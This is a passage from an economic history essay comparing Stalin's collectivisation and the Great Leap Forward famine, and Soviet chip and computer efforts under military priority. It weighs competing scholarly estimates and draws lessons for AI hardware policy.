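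Cheremukhin and colleagues later dropped their welfare estimates. The 2014 draft leaves out the welfare effects of Stalin's policies because calculating them would mean having to "take a stand on the costs of the lives lost". The abstract of the published article, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017), gives no welfare figures either. It keeps the findings on monopoly and on poor productivity in both sectors, and still reports no evidence for the "Big Push" theory that massive state investment makes industry more productive. The figures of 24, 16 and 1 per cent therefore come from the earlier working paper, and quoting them as the team's settled view goes too far.

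Guriev acknowledges other gaps in the model. It ignores skills because he and his colleagues could not find reliable data on them for the years before 1917, so part of the wage gap in those years may reflect the cost of learning a trade. It also has only one kind of consumer, although peasants suffered most in the famine, so the working paper treats its estimate of the losses as a lower bound.

Another difficulty with the method is that Cheremukhin and colleagues choose the wedges to make their model reproduce the data exactly, so a good fit is not evidence for it. Allen's model could have missed by a wide margin but came within 6 per cent. But Allen had to decide how capital would be divided between branches and how readily villagers would move, whereas in the rival model these follow from people's choices. A large wedge shows that something was keeping people out of factories. The claim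 that it was monopoly is an inference, though the factory accounts support it.

### Did people live better?

For decades most Western economists believed that Soviet consumption per head had fallen during the 1930s. Abram Bergson, whose 1961 estimates became standard, adjusted household spending for inflation. This was hard because the same loaf sold at several official prices and at another in the market. Allen instead added up the quantities of food and manufactures the economy produced, using output series that Bergson did not have. He found that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s, and Holland Hunter and Janusz Szyrmer reached a similar figure in 1992.

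Allen also agrees with earlier writers that real wages fell in most urban and industrial jobs. Average consumption could still rise because so many people changed jobs. For example, if 80 villagers consume 100 units each and 20 townspeople consume 200 each, the average is 120. If 15 villagers then move to town and consumption there slips to 190 each, the average rises to 131.5, although the remaining villagers are no better off and the original townspeople are worse off. By Allen's account, most of the Soviet increase went to people who moved from the country to the city, with smaller gains for townspeople who moved into better-paid work and for employees in administration, health and education.

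Town life also cost more, so some of the extra consumption may have paid for things that villagers did not need. That would reduce the migrants' gain without removing it.

Those who stayed on the land did worse, and Allen argues that they helped finance industrialisation. The state bought grain cheaply, sold food at much higher prices and kept the difference as turnover tax, which helped pay for the investment boom. Some historians had concluded that peasants did not finance industrialisation, because high food prices on the free farm markets meant that the prices farmers received rose overall relative to the prices they paid. In Allen's simulations, the boom reduced peasant incomes under collectivisation but not when peasants could trade freely. He concludes that Stalin carried out what Preobrazhensky had proposed.

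Other historians doubt that consumption rose at all. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024) report in their survey of the field, *New Russian Economic History*, that R. W. Davies and his co-authors criticise Allen's estimate of the farm produce left for people to eat, a residual that inherits any error in the figures used to calculate it. They prefer the surveys in which Soviet officials asked families what they ate. They also find that households held more unspent cash in the late 1930s and that farm-market prices rose, which suggests that people had money but too few goods to spend it on.

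Stephen Wheatcroft uses household surveys to show some decline in calories per person between the wars, and Sergei Nefedov, looking only at farm families, finds a fall of 20 per cent between the mid-1920s and 1937. Yet Wheatcroft's series also show death rates falling and average height rising, though more slowly than before 1917. Allen cites figures in which life expectancy rose by three years for men and five for women over the 1930s. Better medical care could account for some of these improvements even if people were eating less.

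I would not put much weight on the exact figure of a quarter, because it depends heavily on one estimate of farm produce. We can be more confident that the gains were uneven. Many people moved from poor villages to somewhat less poor towns, while many who stayed behind ate worse than they had in the 1920s.

### The famine of 1932–33

None of these averages includes the people who died. Zhuravskaya and colleagues give a range of 5 million to 10.8 million deaths in the famine of 1932–33, and use the midpoint of 7.9 million in their table. The range is wide because records are incomplete. Ukraine, where people call the famine the Holodomor, had the most deaths, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. The North Caucasus and the Volga region also suffered badly.

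The famine followed several years of open conflict between the state and the peasantry. The Cheremukhin working paper counts 63 peasant riots in 1926 and 1927 combined, 1,300 in 1929, and more than 6,500 in March 1930 alone, with 1.4 million people taking part. By then officials had begun to exile the better-off families they called kulaks. In 1933 the government introduced internal passports, which kept hungry villagers from moving to the towns for food.

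Allen argues that the country had enough food to prevent mass death. He estimates that 2,022 calories per person per day were available in 1932, almost the same as the 2,030 available in 1929, when there was no famine. The difference was in who received the food, which was a matter of policy. But he also gives a figure of 2,500 calories for "the late 1920s", which is hard to reconcile with 2,030 in 1929 unless that year was unusually poor. Measured against 2,500, supplies in 1932 had fallen by nearly a fifth, and the shortage would explain more of the hunger.

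His conclusion probably holds, because his critics reach it from different evidence. Cheremukhin and colleagues note in the 2014 draft that farm output per head in 1931–33 was lower than in 1928 but still higher than in the late nineteenth century, and more than people needed to survive. They blame the way the state collected and distributed food, which left the countryside with less than the cities and hit some of the most fertile regions hardest.

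The fall in output still did harm. A country with a large surplus can survive a bad decision about where to send its grain, but Soviet supplies were so close to the minimum that, once the state had taken its quota for the towns and for export, some villages had too little left to keep people alive.

### The Tsars, Japan and the New Economic Policy

Whether the Soviet economy did well depends heavily on what it is compared with. Output per head in the Russian Empire grew by 1.91 per cent a year between 1885 and 1913. Had it kept growing at that rate, it would have been about 67 per cent above its 1913 level by 1940. Cheremukhin and colleagues find that the Soviet Union was just above this trend by then. They value output at 1913 prices, which makes Soviet growth look faster, because manufactured goods were expensive in 1913 and their output grew fastest. Harrison's figure of a 50 per cent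 rise puts the country about a tenth below the trend.

Part of the growth after 1928 was also easy to achieve. War and revolution had destroyed much capital, and when machines are scarce, each new one adds a lot to output. Even an economy with all the Tsarist obstacles would have grown quickly from the same starting point.

Allen does not believe the Tsarist trend could have continued. He calculates that more than half of the growth before 1913 came from farming and from transporting and trading grain, helped by a rising world price of wheat. That price collapsed between the wars, and other exporters such as Australia and Argentina stagnated or declined. He thinks that without the revolution, Russia would have looked more like Latin America, or even India, than like Western Europe.

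One newer study partly supports him. As Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe it, Korolev (2021) forecasts how Russia would have grown without the revolution, based on the later growth of countries that had grown similarly to Russia in the three decades before 1917. In the forecast, Russia grows steadily through the 1920s. The results for the 1930s vary with the assumptions, but in most of them Russia is poorer than the Soviet Union actually was.

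The Soviet record looks weaker when compared with Japan's. Before the First World War, Japan had about the same income per head as Russia, similar growth and similar obstacles to moving workers off the land. Between the wars it reduced some of those obstacles without collectivising its farms, and its industrial productivity growth accelerated. The working paper estimates that a typical consumer born in Japan in 1928 was about 31 per cent better off than one born in Russia. Allen accepts that Japan did best, and ranks the Soviet Union second among the countries that were poor in 1928. But he regards Japan as unique, because its government had modernised the country's institutions far more thoroughly than any Tsar contemplated. Guriev replies that Japan's example shows what better policies could have done for Russia. Their disagreement is therefore about politics, and neither model can show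 whether a Russian government would have adopted Japan's policies.

The NEP is the nearest alternative, since it was Soviet policy until 1928 and could have continued. The two models give similar results for it. Cheremukhin and colleagues assume that without collectivisation, productivity would not have fallen, but moving people and capital into industry would have remained hard. If productivity had then grown at the slow Tsarist rate, output would have been higher than Stalin's in the early years and slightly lower by the end of the 1930s. If it had grown as fast as Japan's, the NEP economy would have done far better, and consumers would have gained 20 per cent. In Allen's model, the NEP economy is also ahead of Stalin's in the mid-1930s and slightly behind by 1939.

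Allen's version of the NEP differs greatly from the one that existed in 1927, when state firms were supposed to make a profit and little investment went into heavy industry. He keeps the free grain trade and adds Stalin's investment and soft budgets, a combination that had already left the towns short of grain by 1928. It works in the simulation largely because Allen assumes that farm output would have kept growing. In *Farm to Factory*, his 2003 book setting out the model, farm output without collectivisation is at one point 51 per cent higher than with it, and still 16 per cent higher in 1939. With that much more food, townspeople can eat even if peasants sell a smaller share of the harvest.

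Even if farms had produced more grain, peasants might not have sold it. A programme that put even more resources into steel could have worsened the shortage of goods that made them hold grain back. The assumption that output would have been higher is more reasonable, because the country lost so many animals and skilled farmers to collectivisation. To obtain the grain without force, the government would probably have had to pay more for it or make more consumer goods, and accept somewhat slower growth in heavy industry.

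Even so, both sides regard collectivisation as extremely harmful and unnecessary for rapid growth. Allen, who defends the investment programme, writes that collectivisation added little to industrial output and caused the most avoidable deaths of any Stalinist policy. Guriev thinks the economy would have done substantially better under the NEP without collectivisation. They still disagree about whether heavy industry needed central planning. Collectivisation did give the state a secure hold on the harvest, which mattered to leaders who expected a war, but neither model measures that benefit.

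## How did the Great Leap Forward's steel drive end in famine?

Collectivisation had given the Soviet state firm control of the harvest, and China's leaders built a similar system in the 1950s. The state became the only legal buyer and seller of grain in 1953 (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, 2016). By the end of 1958 most villagers belonged to communes of several thousand households, which stored the grain and cooked the meals. Villagers could not keep their own grain or leave to look for food. The government could therefore move grain and workers into industry very quickly, but it had also abolished the market prices that would have shown when food was running short.

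### From steel targets to food shortages

In November 1957 Mao Zedong declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years, echoing Nikita Khrushchev's promise that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had wanted a slower pace. Mao attacked them at party meetings in 1958 until they confessed to mistakes, and cautious provincial leaders lost their posts. According to Bevin Alexander's *The Great Famine*, the state first planned to make 6.2 million tonnes of steel in 1958, 19 per cent more than the year before, but by August Mao had persuaded the Politburo to aim for 8.5 million.

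Most investment went to heavy industry. As the investment rate climbed to nearly 44 per cent, the share of national income left for consumption fell from 75 per cent in 1957 to 56 per cent in 1959. National income would have had to grow by a third in those two years to keep consumption from falling.

The new factories and furnaces also needed workers. According to figures used by An and colleagues, the farm workforce fell from 193 million in 1957 to 155 million in 1958. Fan and colleagues estimate that 41 million people left farming. About 17 million of them went into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside, and 16 million moved to the cities. Those who left were probably the more productive workers. A former commune official in Henan province remembered 1958 as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest", and in some places grain rotted in the fields.

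Villagers fed their backyard furnaces with scrap metal and heated them with wood and coal. The government admitted that the iron was poor and could meet only "rural requirements", but statisticians still counted it. Official steel output more than tripled between 1957 and 1960, then fell almost to its 1957 level in 1961, so the figures exaggerate what China gained from this labour.

Local officials were meanwhile competing to report the largest harvests. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong claimed about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. The real national average for all grain that year was roughly 1.6 tonnes per hectare. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures exaggerated their harvests, from Jilin, which added 13 per cent, to Shandong, which reported four times the real amount.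 In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of farming, allowed for exaggeration and still estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes. He guaranteed Mao at least 375 million. The government's later figure is 200 million, and An and colleagues suspect this is still about 6 per cent too high.

China's leaders began to worry about where to store all the grain. Mao proposed planting less, and the area sown to grain fell by 13 per cent between 1957 and 1959. Grain procurement and exports both rose, and the exports paid for imported machinery. The table combines harvest and procurement figures from An and colleagues with trade and mortality figures from Fan and colleagues.

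| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain output (million tonnes) | 195 | 200 | 170 | 143 | 148 |
| Procurement (million tonnes) | 46 | 52 | 64 | 47 | 37 |
| Procurement as a share of output | 24% | 26% | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| Grain left per rural person (kg) | 273 | 268 | 193 | 182 | 209 |
| Net grain exports (million tonnes) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | -4.5 |
| Excess deaths (millions) | – | about 1 | 4.1 | 10.1 | 2.1 |

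People live on an autumn harvest for much of the following year, so the procurement of late 1959 did most of its damage in the first months of 1960.

Guangshan county in Henan shows how a false harvest report could leave villages without grain. Officials there reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the real one was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, which was just under a third of the reported harvest but 85 per cent of the real one. When peasants had delivered 62,500 tonnes and could collect no more, the officials launched a brutal campaign against people they accused of hiding grain.

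### How many people died

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites death toll estimates of 16.5 million from Ansley Coale, 30 million from Judith Banister and 45 million from the historian Frank Dikötter. According to Facts and Details' *Great Famine of Maoist-Era China*, the estimates differ because scholars make different assumptions about how many people would have died in normal times and how many famine deaths the official statistics missed. The yearly figures in the table add up to about 17 million, near the bottom of the range, because they are based on official death rates.

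Most of the dead lived in the countryside, and the old and the very young were the most vulnerable. The national death rate rose from 12 per thousand in 1958 to 25 per thousand in 1960. It reached 69 per thousand in Anhui province but only 18 in neighbouring Jiangsu. *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2019) also cites estimates that couples lost or postponed 30 to 33 million births.

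### Why the harvest collapsed

The Chinese government blamed the weather and called 1959 to 1961 the "three years of natural calamities". The weather was bad, but equally bad weather in the past had not reduced the national harvest nearly as much.

An and colleagues propose that hunger itself reduced the harvest. In their model a peasant's capacity for work in year t, written h, depends on past and present food:

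h(t) = δ·h(t-1) + c(t)

c is the food the worker eats that year, which is whatever the state left him after the last harvest, and δ is the part of last year's capacity that carries over. If a planner takes too much grain this autumn, next autumn's crop will be smaller, even if no more workers leave the land. In one simulation, the planner thinks collective farming has raised productivity by 40 per cent when it has actually lowered it by 5. He moves workers to industry and takes more grain. The harvest falls because there are fewer farm workers and each produces a little less, then falls again because those who remain are hungry.

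To measure these effects, An, Li and Yang fitted an equation to provincial harvests, using official data and a survey of local archives and farming experts. Seventeen provinces had complete data up to 1977. They estimated δ at 0.29, meaning that a peasant lost about 71 per cent of his capacity in a year unless he ate enough to replace it. Leaving villages with 10 per cent less grain reduced the harvest by about 4 per cent. The 2001 working paper broke down the fall in output from 1957 to 1960 as follows.

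| Cause | Share of the fall in grain output |
|---|---|
| Procurement that left peasants underfed | 51.7% |
| Diversion of resources from grain, in total | 28.6% |
| – work on steel and other projects | 13.7% |
| – less land sown to grain | 7.7% |
| – fewer farm workers | 5.1% |
| – fewer draft animals, net of new machinery | 2.6% |
| Communal kitchens and similar radical policies | 17.5% |
| Weather | 16.2% |
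| More fertiliser and irrigation | -15.8% |

The communal kitchens appear in the table because they served free meals and wasted a great deal of food.

Li and Yang's 2005 journal article, *The Great Leap Forward*, attributes 61 per cent of the fall to procurement and diversion together, down from 80 per cent in the earlier working paper. The published figure should take precedence, but the abstract does not divide it between the two policies, so the working paper's breakdown remains a rough guide to their relative size. A revision of nearly twenty percentage points suggests that such shares depend heavily on the data and the equation used.

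These studies explain the bad harvest, but a bad harvest does not necessarily kill millions of people. Lin and Yang argue in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* that the collapse of output and the famine require separate explanations.

### Why the better farming regions suffered more

Meng and colleagues calculate that after procurement, the 1959 harvest left the rural population of 19 provinces with 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. The 804 figure looks very low for people who had to get through a winter and plant a crop, and the 2,329 apparently makes no deduction for seed or animal feed. At their rate of conversion, the 193 kilograms in the table above come to only about 1,900 calories. Even that should have been enough to prevent starvation on such a scale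 if everyone had received an equal share, so some villages must have kept far less than others.

Meng, Qian and Yared find that during the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per head. In ordinary years, they find no clear relation between the two. Because official harvest figures from the famine years are suspect, they estimated output from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They then looked for the same pattern in 511 counties, using the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth. Counties with good growing conditions had unusually few survivors among people born around the time of the famine.

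Their explanation is the way the state set its quotas. Officials fixed procurement in advance, in practice from harvests two or more years earlier, and tried to take everything above what villagers needed to live and farm. Let T be the expected harvest per person, Q the real harvest and s the amount a person needs. The quota is then T - s, and the villagers keep

Q - (T - s) = s - (T - Q)

The food people keep falls short of their needs by the difference between the expected and the real harvest. Suppose each person needs 100 units, and planners expect a harvest of 200 per person in a rich region and 120 in a poor one, so they set quotas of 100 and 20. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected, the rich region grows 160 and keeps 60, while the poor region grows 96 and keeps 76. People in the rich region go hungrier because the state had planned to take more from them.

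Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. They also tested whether mortality was higher in provinces whose leaders had pursued the Leap more eagerly. Growth in steel output, cuts in grain land and attendance at communal kitchens explained little about where people died. This does not rule out the steel drive as a cause, because a comparison between provinces cannot detect damage that affected them all equally.

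Kasahara and Li object that the evidence on procurement comes from only 19 provinces and is not adjusted for lasting differences between them. They collected county death rates and estimated how many fewer people would have died in 1960 if one condition in 1959 had been the same as in 1957.

| Condition restored to its 1957 state | Reduction in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest procured | 61% |
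| Size of the harvest | 45% |
| Rules for setting procurement | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The reductions overlap, so they cannot be added up. A village might have survived a poor harvest if the state had taken less grain, or survived a high quota if the harvest had been good. The harvest was smaller in large part because farmers planted grain on less land.

### What did Beijing know?

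Meng, Qian and Yared describe a government with too few officials and too little information to correct its quotas in time. Fan and colleagues reply that it had done so before. Hubei province sent 370,000 tonnes of grain to other regions in 1953, but after the floods of 1954 the central government sent Hubei 450,000 tonnes. This leaves the question of why the government did nothing similar in 1959.

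This question can be tested because different officials controlled different flows of grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining procured grain went back to villages in need, and they often drew on local granaries without telling Beijing. If a level of government knew about a shortage and wanted to relieve it, it should have adjusted the flow it controlled. The table shows how each flow changed for every tonne by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

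| Year | Grain sent out of the province (tonnes) | Grain returned to its villages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | -0.28 | +0.22 |
| 1956 | -0.29 | +0.26 |
| 1959 | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| 1960 | -0.04 | +0.11 |
| 1961 | -0.12 | +0.05 |

In 1959 and 1960, the provinces with the worst harvests were returning more grain to their villages, but the transfers Beijing controlled show no reliable response until 1961. Measures of the famine based on deaths and births give much the same timing. Fan, Xiong and Zhou conclude that local officials knew about the famine two years before the central leadership.

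Other evidence supports them. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders covered up the deaths, and Mao didn't hear about them until October 1960. He then sent colleagues to investigate other regions and told his bodyguards to report on their home villages. Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, grasped the scale of the disaster only after spending two months in his native Hunan in early 1961.

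But the grain transfers show only when Beijing acted. A government that knew about the famine and chose to wait would have left the same pattern. Fan, Xiong and Zhou rule this out because the party depended on peasant support, Mao knew that famines had helped bring down dynasties, and he lost authority when the disaster became known. These political arguments are reasonable, but they do not come from the data.

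A few local officials also warned of grain shortages in 1959, but the central government told them to find their own solutions. An and colleagues say that the government began to moderate its policies early that year as it learned of problems on the farms, and *Stalin's and Mao's Famines* also describes the 1959 retreat as a response to famine. At a party conference in Lushan that summer, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Leap and the false harvest reports. Mao removed him, and the Leap regained speed. Kasahara and Li's *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2017), an earlier draft of their study, cites work claiming that the leadership knew some people were starving while grain exports rose.

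By late 1959 China's leaders probably knew that the harvest reports were false and that some people were hungry, but had little idea how many. On 22 August they had cut their estimate of the 1958 harvest from 375 to 250 million tonnes, which was still a quarter too high. The state procured 64 million tonnes in 1959, or 38 per cent of the crop, but if leaders expected another harvest of about 250 million tonnes, they would have put the share at about 26 per cent, hardly more than in 1957.

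The leaders had helped to create this ignorance by closing the grain markets and punishing people who advised caution. From 1958 the central government also gave most counties unrealistically high targets for grain yields, so officials who exaggerated their harvests were reporting what Beijing had asked for. The targets varied with a county's location, and Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, used this variation to estimate the effect of a higher target. They found that an increase of one standard deviation led to more grain procurement and to 18 extra deaths per thousand people in 1960.

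### How much of the disaster was due to steel?

A government can invest heavily in chips without taking anyone's food. The steel drive is therefore a weaker precedent for AI hardware if the famine came mostly from the grain procurement and false reports that accompanied the drive, rather than from the drive itself.

The most direct damage came from taking people off the farms. In the 2001 working paper, fewer farm workers and the diversion of labour to steel and other projects together account for about 19 per cent of the fall in grain output. If the proportions stayed the same in the published article, the figure would be about 14 per cent. Even this estimate includes work on irrigation and land reclamation, because An and colleagues used steel output as a stand-in for all such projects. The loss of land and draft animals had less to do with steel. Leaders took land out of grain production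 partly because they believed they had too much grain, and peasants got rid of draft animals because they feared the communes would take them without fair payment.

Industrialisation also increased the demand for grain. In 1956 a worker doing hard labour received a ration of 20 kilograms a month. At that rate, the 16.4 million villagers whom the government recruited to the cities in 1958 would have needed about 4 million tonnes a year. Exports rose by another 2.2 million tonnes between 1957 and 1959. Together, the rations and extra exports come to about 6 million tonnes, a third of the increase in procurement over the same two years. The true share is probably higher, because some workers had families to feed and the cities kept growing. *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016) puts the growth of the urban population at 15 per cent in 1959 alone. But the rest of the increase is large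 enough to suggest that the state took much of the extra grain simply because it believed the grain was there.

Events in 1961 also point towards procurement and information as causes of the famine. The 1960 harvest left villagers with less grain per head than the one before, yet deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961. By then the government had reduced procurement, sent grain to the villages and imported 5.8 million tonnes. It had also let households cook for themselves again and grow sweet potatoes on small plots. Some of the weakest people had already died, which would have lowered the death rate anyway, but the change in policy probably saved many lives. The same change could have saved lives a year earlier, since in 1960 the country had 16.5 million tonnes of grain in its granaries and was still exporting grain.

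Steel was nevertheless the reason for the hurry. Without the goal of overtaking Britain, Mao would have needed the peasants' grain less and had less reason to silence colleagues who doubted the harvest reports. The drive became a famine because the state could take food from people who had little to spare, while officials were afraid to report that those people were starving. The backyard furnaces would have been wasteful even without the grain seizures and the fear, because officials counted tonnes of iron without asking whether anyone could use it. A government that sets targets in exaflops, a measure of computing capacity, could make the same mistake.

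## What happened to Soviet and Chinese electronics under military priority?

Chips are a closer precedent for AI hardware than steel, and the Soviet and Chinese governments both tried to build a chip industry with military needs in mind. Soviet leaders founded a town outside Moscow for the industry, and China's 1956 science plan made semiconductors one of its few priorities. Both countries built nuclear weapons and satellites, but neither kept up with American and Japanese chipmakers.

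### First call on supplies

Soviet planners routinely promised more materials and machine tools than the country's factories could make, so a large allocation helped a plant only if its manager could collect it. Alexander (1990), in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, explains how military plants collected theirs. Planners met military requirements first and divided the rest among other users, and factories had to finish military orders before starting on others. Military plants also got scarce equipment, including machines the state had bought or stolen abroad, and many of the best workers. If a supplier still fell behind, the local party secretary could take what was missing from a civilian factory, and the Military-Industrial Commission, which policed weapons orders across all the ministries, could force the supplier to comply. The West Siberian gas programme received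 enormous sums but had no comparable enforcement.

The armed forces could also refuse bad goods, whereas a civilian buyer who turned down a shipment might get nothing. Military officers stationed in the factories inspected the output. Even so, *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator*, a study of 1930 to 1950, describes how industry typically exploited its position to deliver substandard weapons until the army's inspectors forced a compromise.

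Civilian industry absorbed the shortages. By several estimates, defence took about 40 per cent of machine-building output. If total output fell from 100 to 90 in a bad year and defence still received its 40, everyone else would get 50 instead of 60. That is a sixth less, compared with a tenth less if all users shared the loss equally. Ericson (1988), in *Priority, Duality, and Penetration in the Soviet Command Economy*, built models in which managers must hit the priority target almost regardless of what else suffers. In these models, civilian output is more erratic than military output. Military plants hold more spare capacity and look more efficient than they are, because much of the burden of their success falls on other sectors.

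Hildebrandt and Staugaard (1991), in *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy*, add that a shock in any sector leaves resources idle in the civilian one. A tractor plant without bearings, for instance, cannot use its steel or workers. Both results follow from the models' assumptions, so they explain how priority could damage civilian industry but do not measure the damage. The rule was also less rigid in practice. According to Alexander, party leaders would fight a sudden change in military requirements if it threatened to wreck established plans.

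### Gross output and chronic shortage

Planners judged most factories by gross output, measured in tonnes, units or rubles, whether or not buyers could use the goods. A factory that stopped to install a better process lost output, and its manager lost his bonus. Allen gives the example of Glavneftemash, which made two-thirds of the country's oilfield equipment. When the government demanded more drilling rigs, Glavneftemash switched its research facilities to current production, which delivered rigs sooner but left nobody developing better ones. From the 1960s onwards, reformers tried to replace gross output with other measures, including profit. They made little progress because factories relied on each other's output, so a pause at one could stop production at many others.

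Kornai traced chronic shortage to the soft budget constraint. If cost does not limit what enterprises demand, they want more however much the economy produces. Managers who expect shortages then hoard whatever they can get, which leaves even less for others. Alexander mostly blames planners for deliberately setting targets too high for the available supplies in order to keep managers working hard. The two explanations are compatible, since overambitious targets give managers a reason to over-order and soft budgets let them do it.

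Some organisations went beyond hoarding and made their own supplies. The Ministry of Aviation Industry had its own aluminium works and rubber plants for aircraft tyres. This protected aircraft production, but it meant that aircraft specialists were also running tyre factories.

Even when the Soviet state bought a complete electronics factory for a favoured product, a shortage of good materials from ordinary Soviet suppliers could still hold back production. A Japanese company built such a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, an expensive, radiation-resistant kind of computer memory suited to military use. The company handed over the finished plant in December 1976, the same year it stopped making the product itself. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that it produced fewer than eight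 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of capacity, because Soviet metals were not good enough.

Soft budgets had been more useful in the 1930s, when there were still idle villagers to put to work. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled, which Allen uses as a sign of labour shortage, rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12.2 per cent in 1985. Sending an engineer to a military institute was now more likely to leave another employer short.

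### Zelenograd and the decision to copy IBM

In May 1962 Nikita Khrushchev visited a Leningrad electronics laboratory run by two men who called themselves Philip Staros and Joseph Berg. They were Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, Americans who had stolen radar designs from the US Army during the Second World War, according to *Soviet Silicon Valley*, a chapter of The Fab's anonymous online history of the chip industry. Kuchment, in *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics*, identified them two decades later. The state was soon building a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, outside Moscow. Its Angstrem plant opened in June 1963 to develop production methods and pass them on to factories elsewhere.

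At another institute, NII-35, engineers were learning to make chips by copying American practice. The CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes a team of 250 people with six chips to reproduce. The planar process, which builds a circuit on the flat surface of a silicon wafer, took more than 300 operations, and the engineers had to learn all of them from scratch. This knowledge was much harder to steal or buy than a design. The engineers could trace the circuit on a finished chip with a microscope, but they could not tell from the chip how hot the furnace had been or how clean the chemicals were.

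Soviet engineers also produced original designs. In 1978 an American company examined a Soviet microprocessor, the K587, and found that its design was original. *Looking inside a vintage Soviet TTL logic integrated circuit (2020)* describes a chip with two unusual features that reduced the number of external parts it needed. The article puts the Soviet Union about nine years behind the United States in integrated circuits and suggests that it would have been further behind without copying.

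The best-known copies were of whole computers. In 1966 the national plan called for a family of machines, later known as Ryad, that could all run the same programs. V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that Soviet factories were making several incompatible computers, and each designer thought his own had a future. In January 1967 an official commission decided that the new family should copy a foreign model exactly so that it could run that model's software. IBM's System/360 was the leading candidate, with British and German alternatives, but the government did not make its final choice until the end of 1969.

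Other sources give different dates. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, treats a 1967 government resolution as decisive. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official had leaked a decision to follow IBM about ten years earlier. These could be stages of one process, with early interest in IBM, a general programme in 1967 and a final choice in 1969. However, the leak is hard to reconcile with Levin's account of scientists still arguing over IBM's design in 1966.

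Cappiello argues that copying IBM was a mistake because it ended much original Soviet research and made progress dependent on an adversary that could restrict exports. Mikhail Sulim, the official who had started the Ryad project, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Levin, who helped make the choice, defends it. He points out that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write comparable system software. IBM's manuals were easy to obtain, and ordinary bookshops sold some of them in Russian translation. The European companies whose machines the government had considered later fell behind IBM.

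Copying IBM's computers meant accepting a delay. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a memorandum from early in the project, found it at least three years behind schedule. Soviet models appeared seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. More original projects also ran late. Engineers in Moscow designed the Elbrus-1 to combine up to ten processors, but almost every machine the CIA's informant knew of had only one, apparently because of problems with the operating system. Soviet publications mentioned a faster successor in 1977, but nobody had produced one by September 1983. Elbrus suggests that a purely Soviet computer family might well have been no closer to IBM.

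The CIA estimated the American lead in late 1984 from the dates when each country first delivered comparable civilian products.

| Technology | American lead (years) |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframe computers | 7–8 |
| Magnetic disk systems | about 10 |

These figures understate the Soviet lag, because a first delivery may be a single machine. For mainframes, the CIA would have added about four years to the lag to account for quality, quantity and performance relative to cost.

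### Too few customers

Levin recalls that in the mid-1960s Soviet officials talked a great deal about how useful computers were, but hardly any prospective user could name a problem that urgently needed one. Managers had little reason to look for such problems, because a shop with guaranteed customers gains little from better stock control, and a factory that introduces automation may miss that year's target. Time magazine reported that the State Bank, the largest bank in the world, had no modern computer system for processing cheques. Aeroflot had bought two American computers in 1975 for about $5 million each to handle international reservations, but still had no computer system for domestic ones. Officials also worried that opponents of the regime might use computers, and restricted access to the machines.

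The Soviet Union made far fewer minicomputers and microprocessors than companies outside the Communist countries. The American company Digital Equipment Corporation had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11 minicomputers worldwide by the end of 1981. In 1979, the Soviet makers of the main domestic series, which included copies of the PDP-11, hoped to reach 1,000 a year by 1982. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which would be about 60,000 to 600,000. Soviet engineers spread this output over about 20 types.

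Low volume makes chips worse as well as more expensive. A new production line spoils many chips, and engineers improve it by finding the steps that do the most damage. American manufacturers told the CIA that large production runs exposed those steps quickly. Economists call the resulting pattern a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If each doubling cut costs by 20 per cent, a producer with a hundredth of its rival's cumulative output would have costs about 4.4 times as high, and one with a thousandth would have costs about nine times as high.

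Sales also pay for research. If a new process cost $100 million to develop, it would add $1.67 to the price of each of 60 million chips, but $167 to each of 600,000. The actual difference was smaller, because many Western companies were competing and each had to pay for its own processes. A government can also pay for development itself, as the Soviet state did, but it must pay again for every new generation of chips, and it still lacks the experience of making millions of them.

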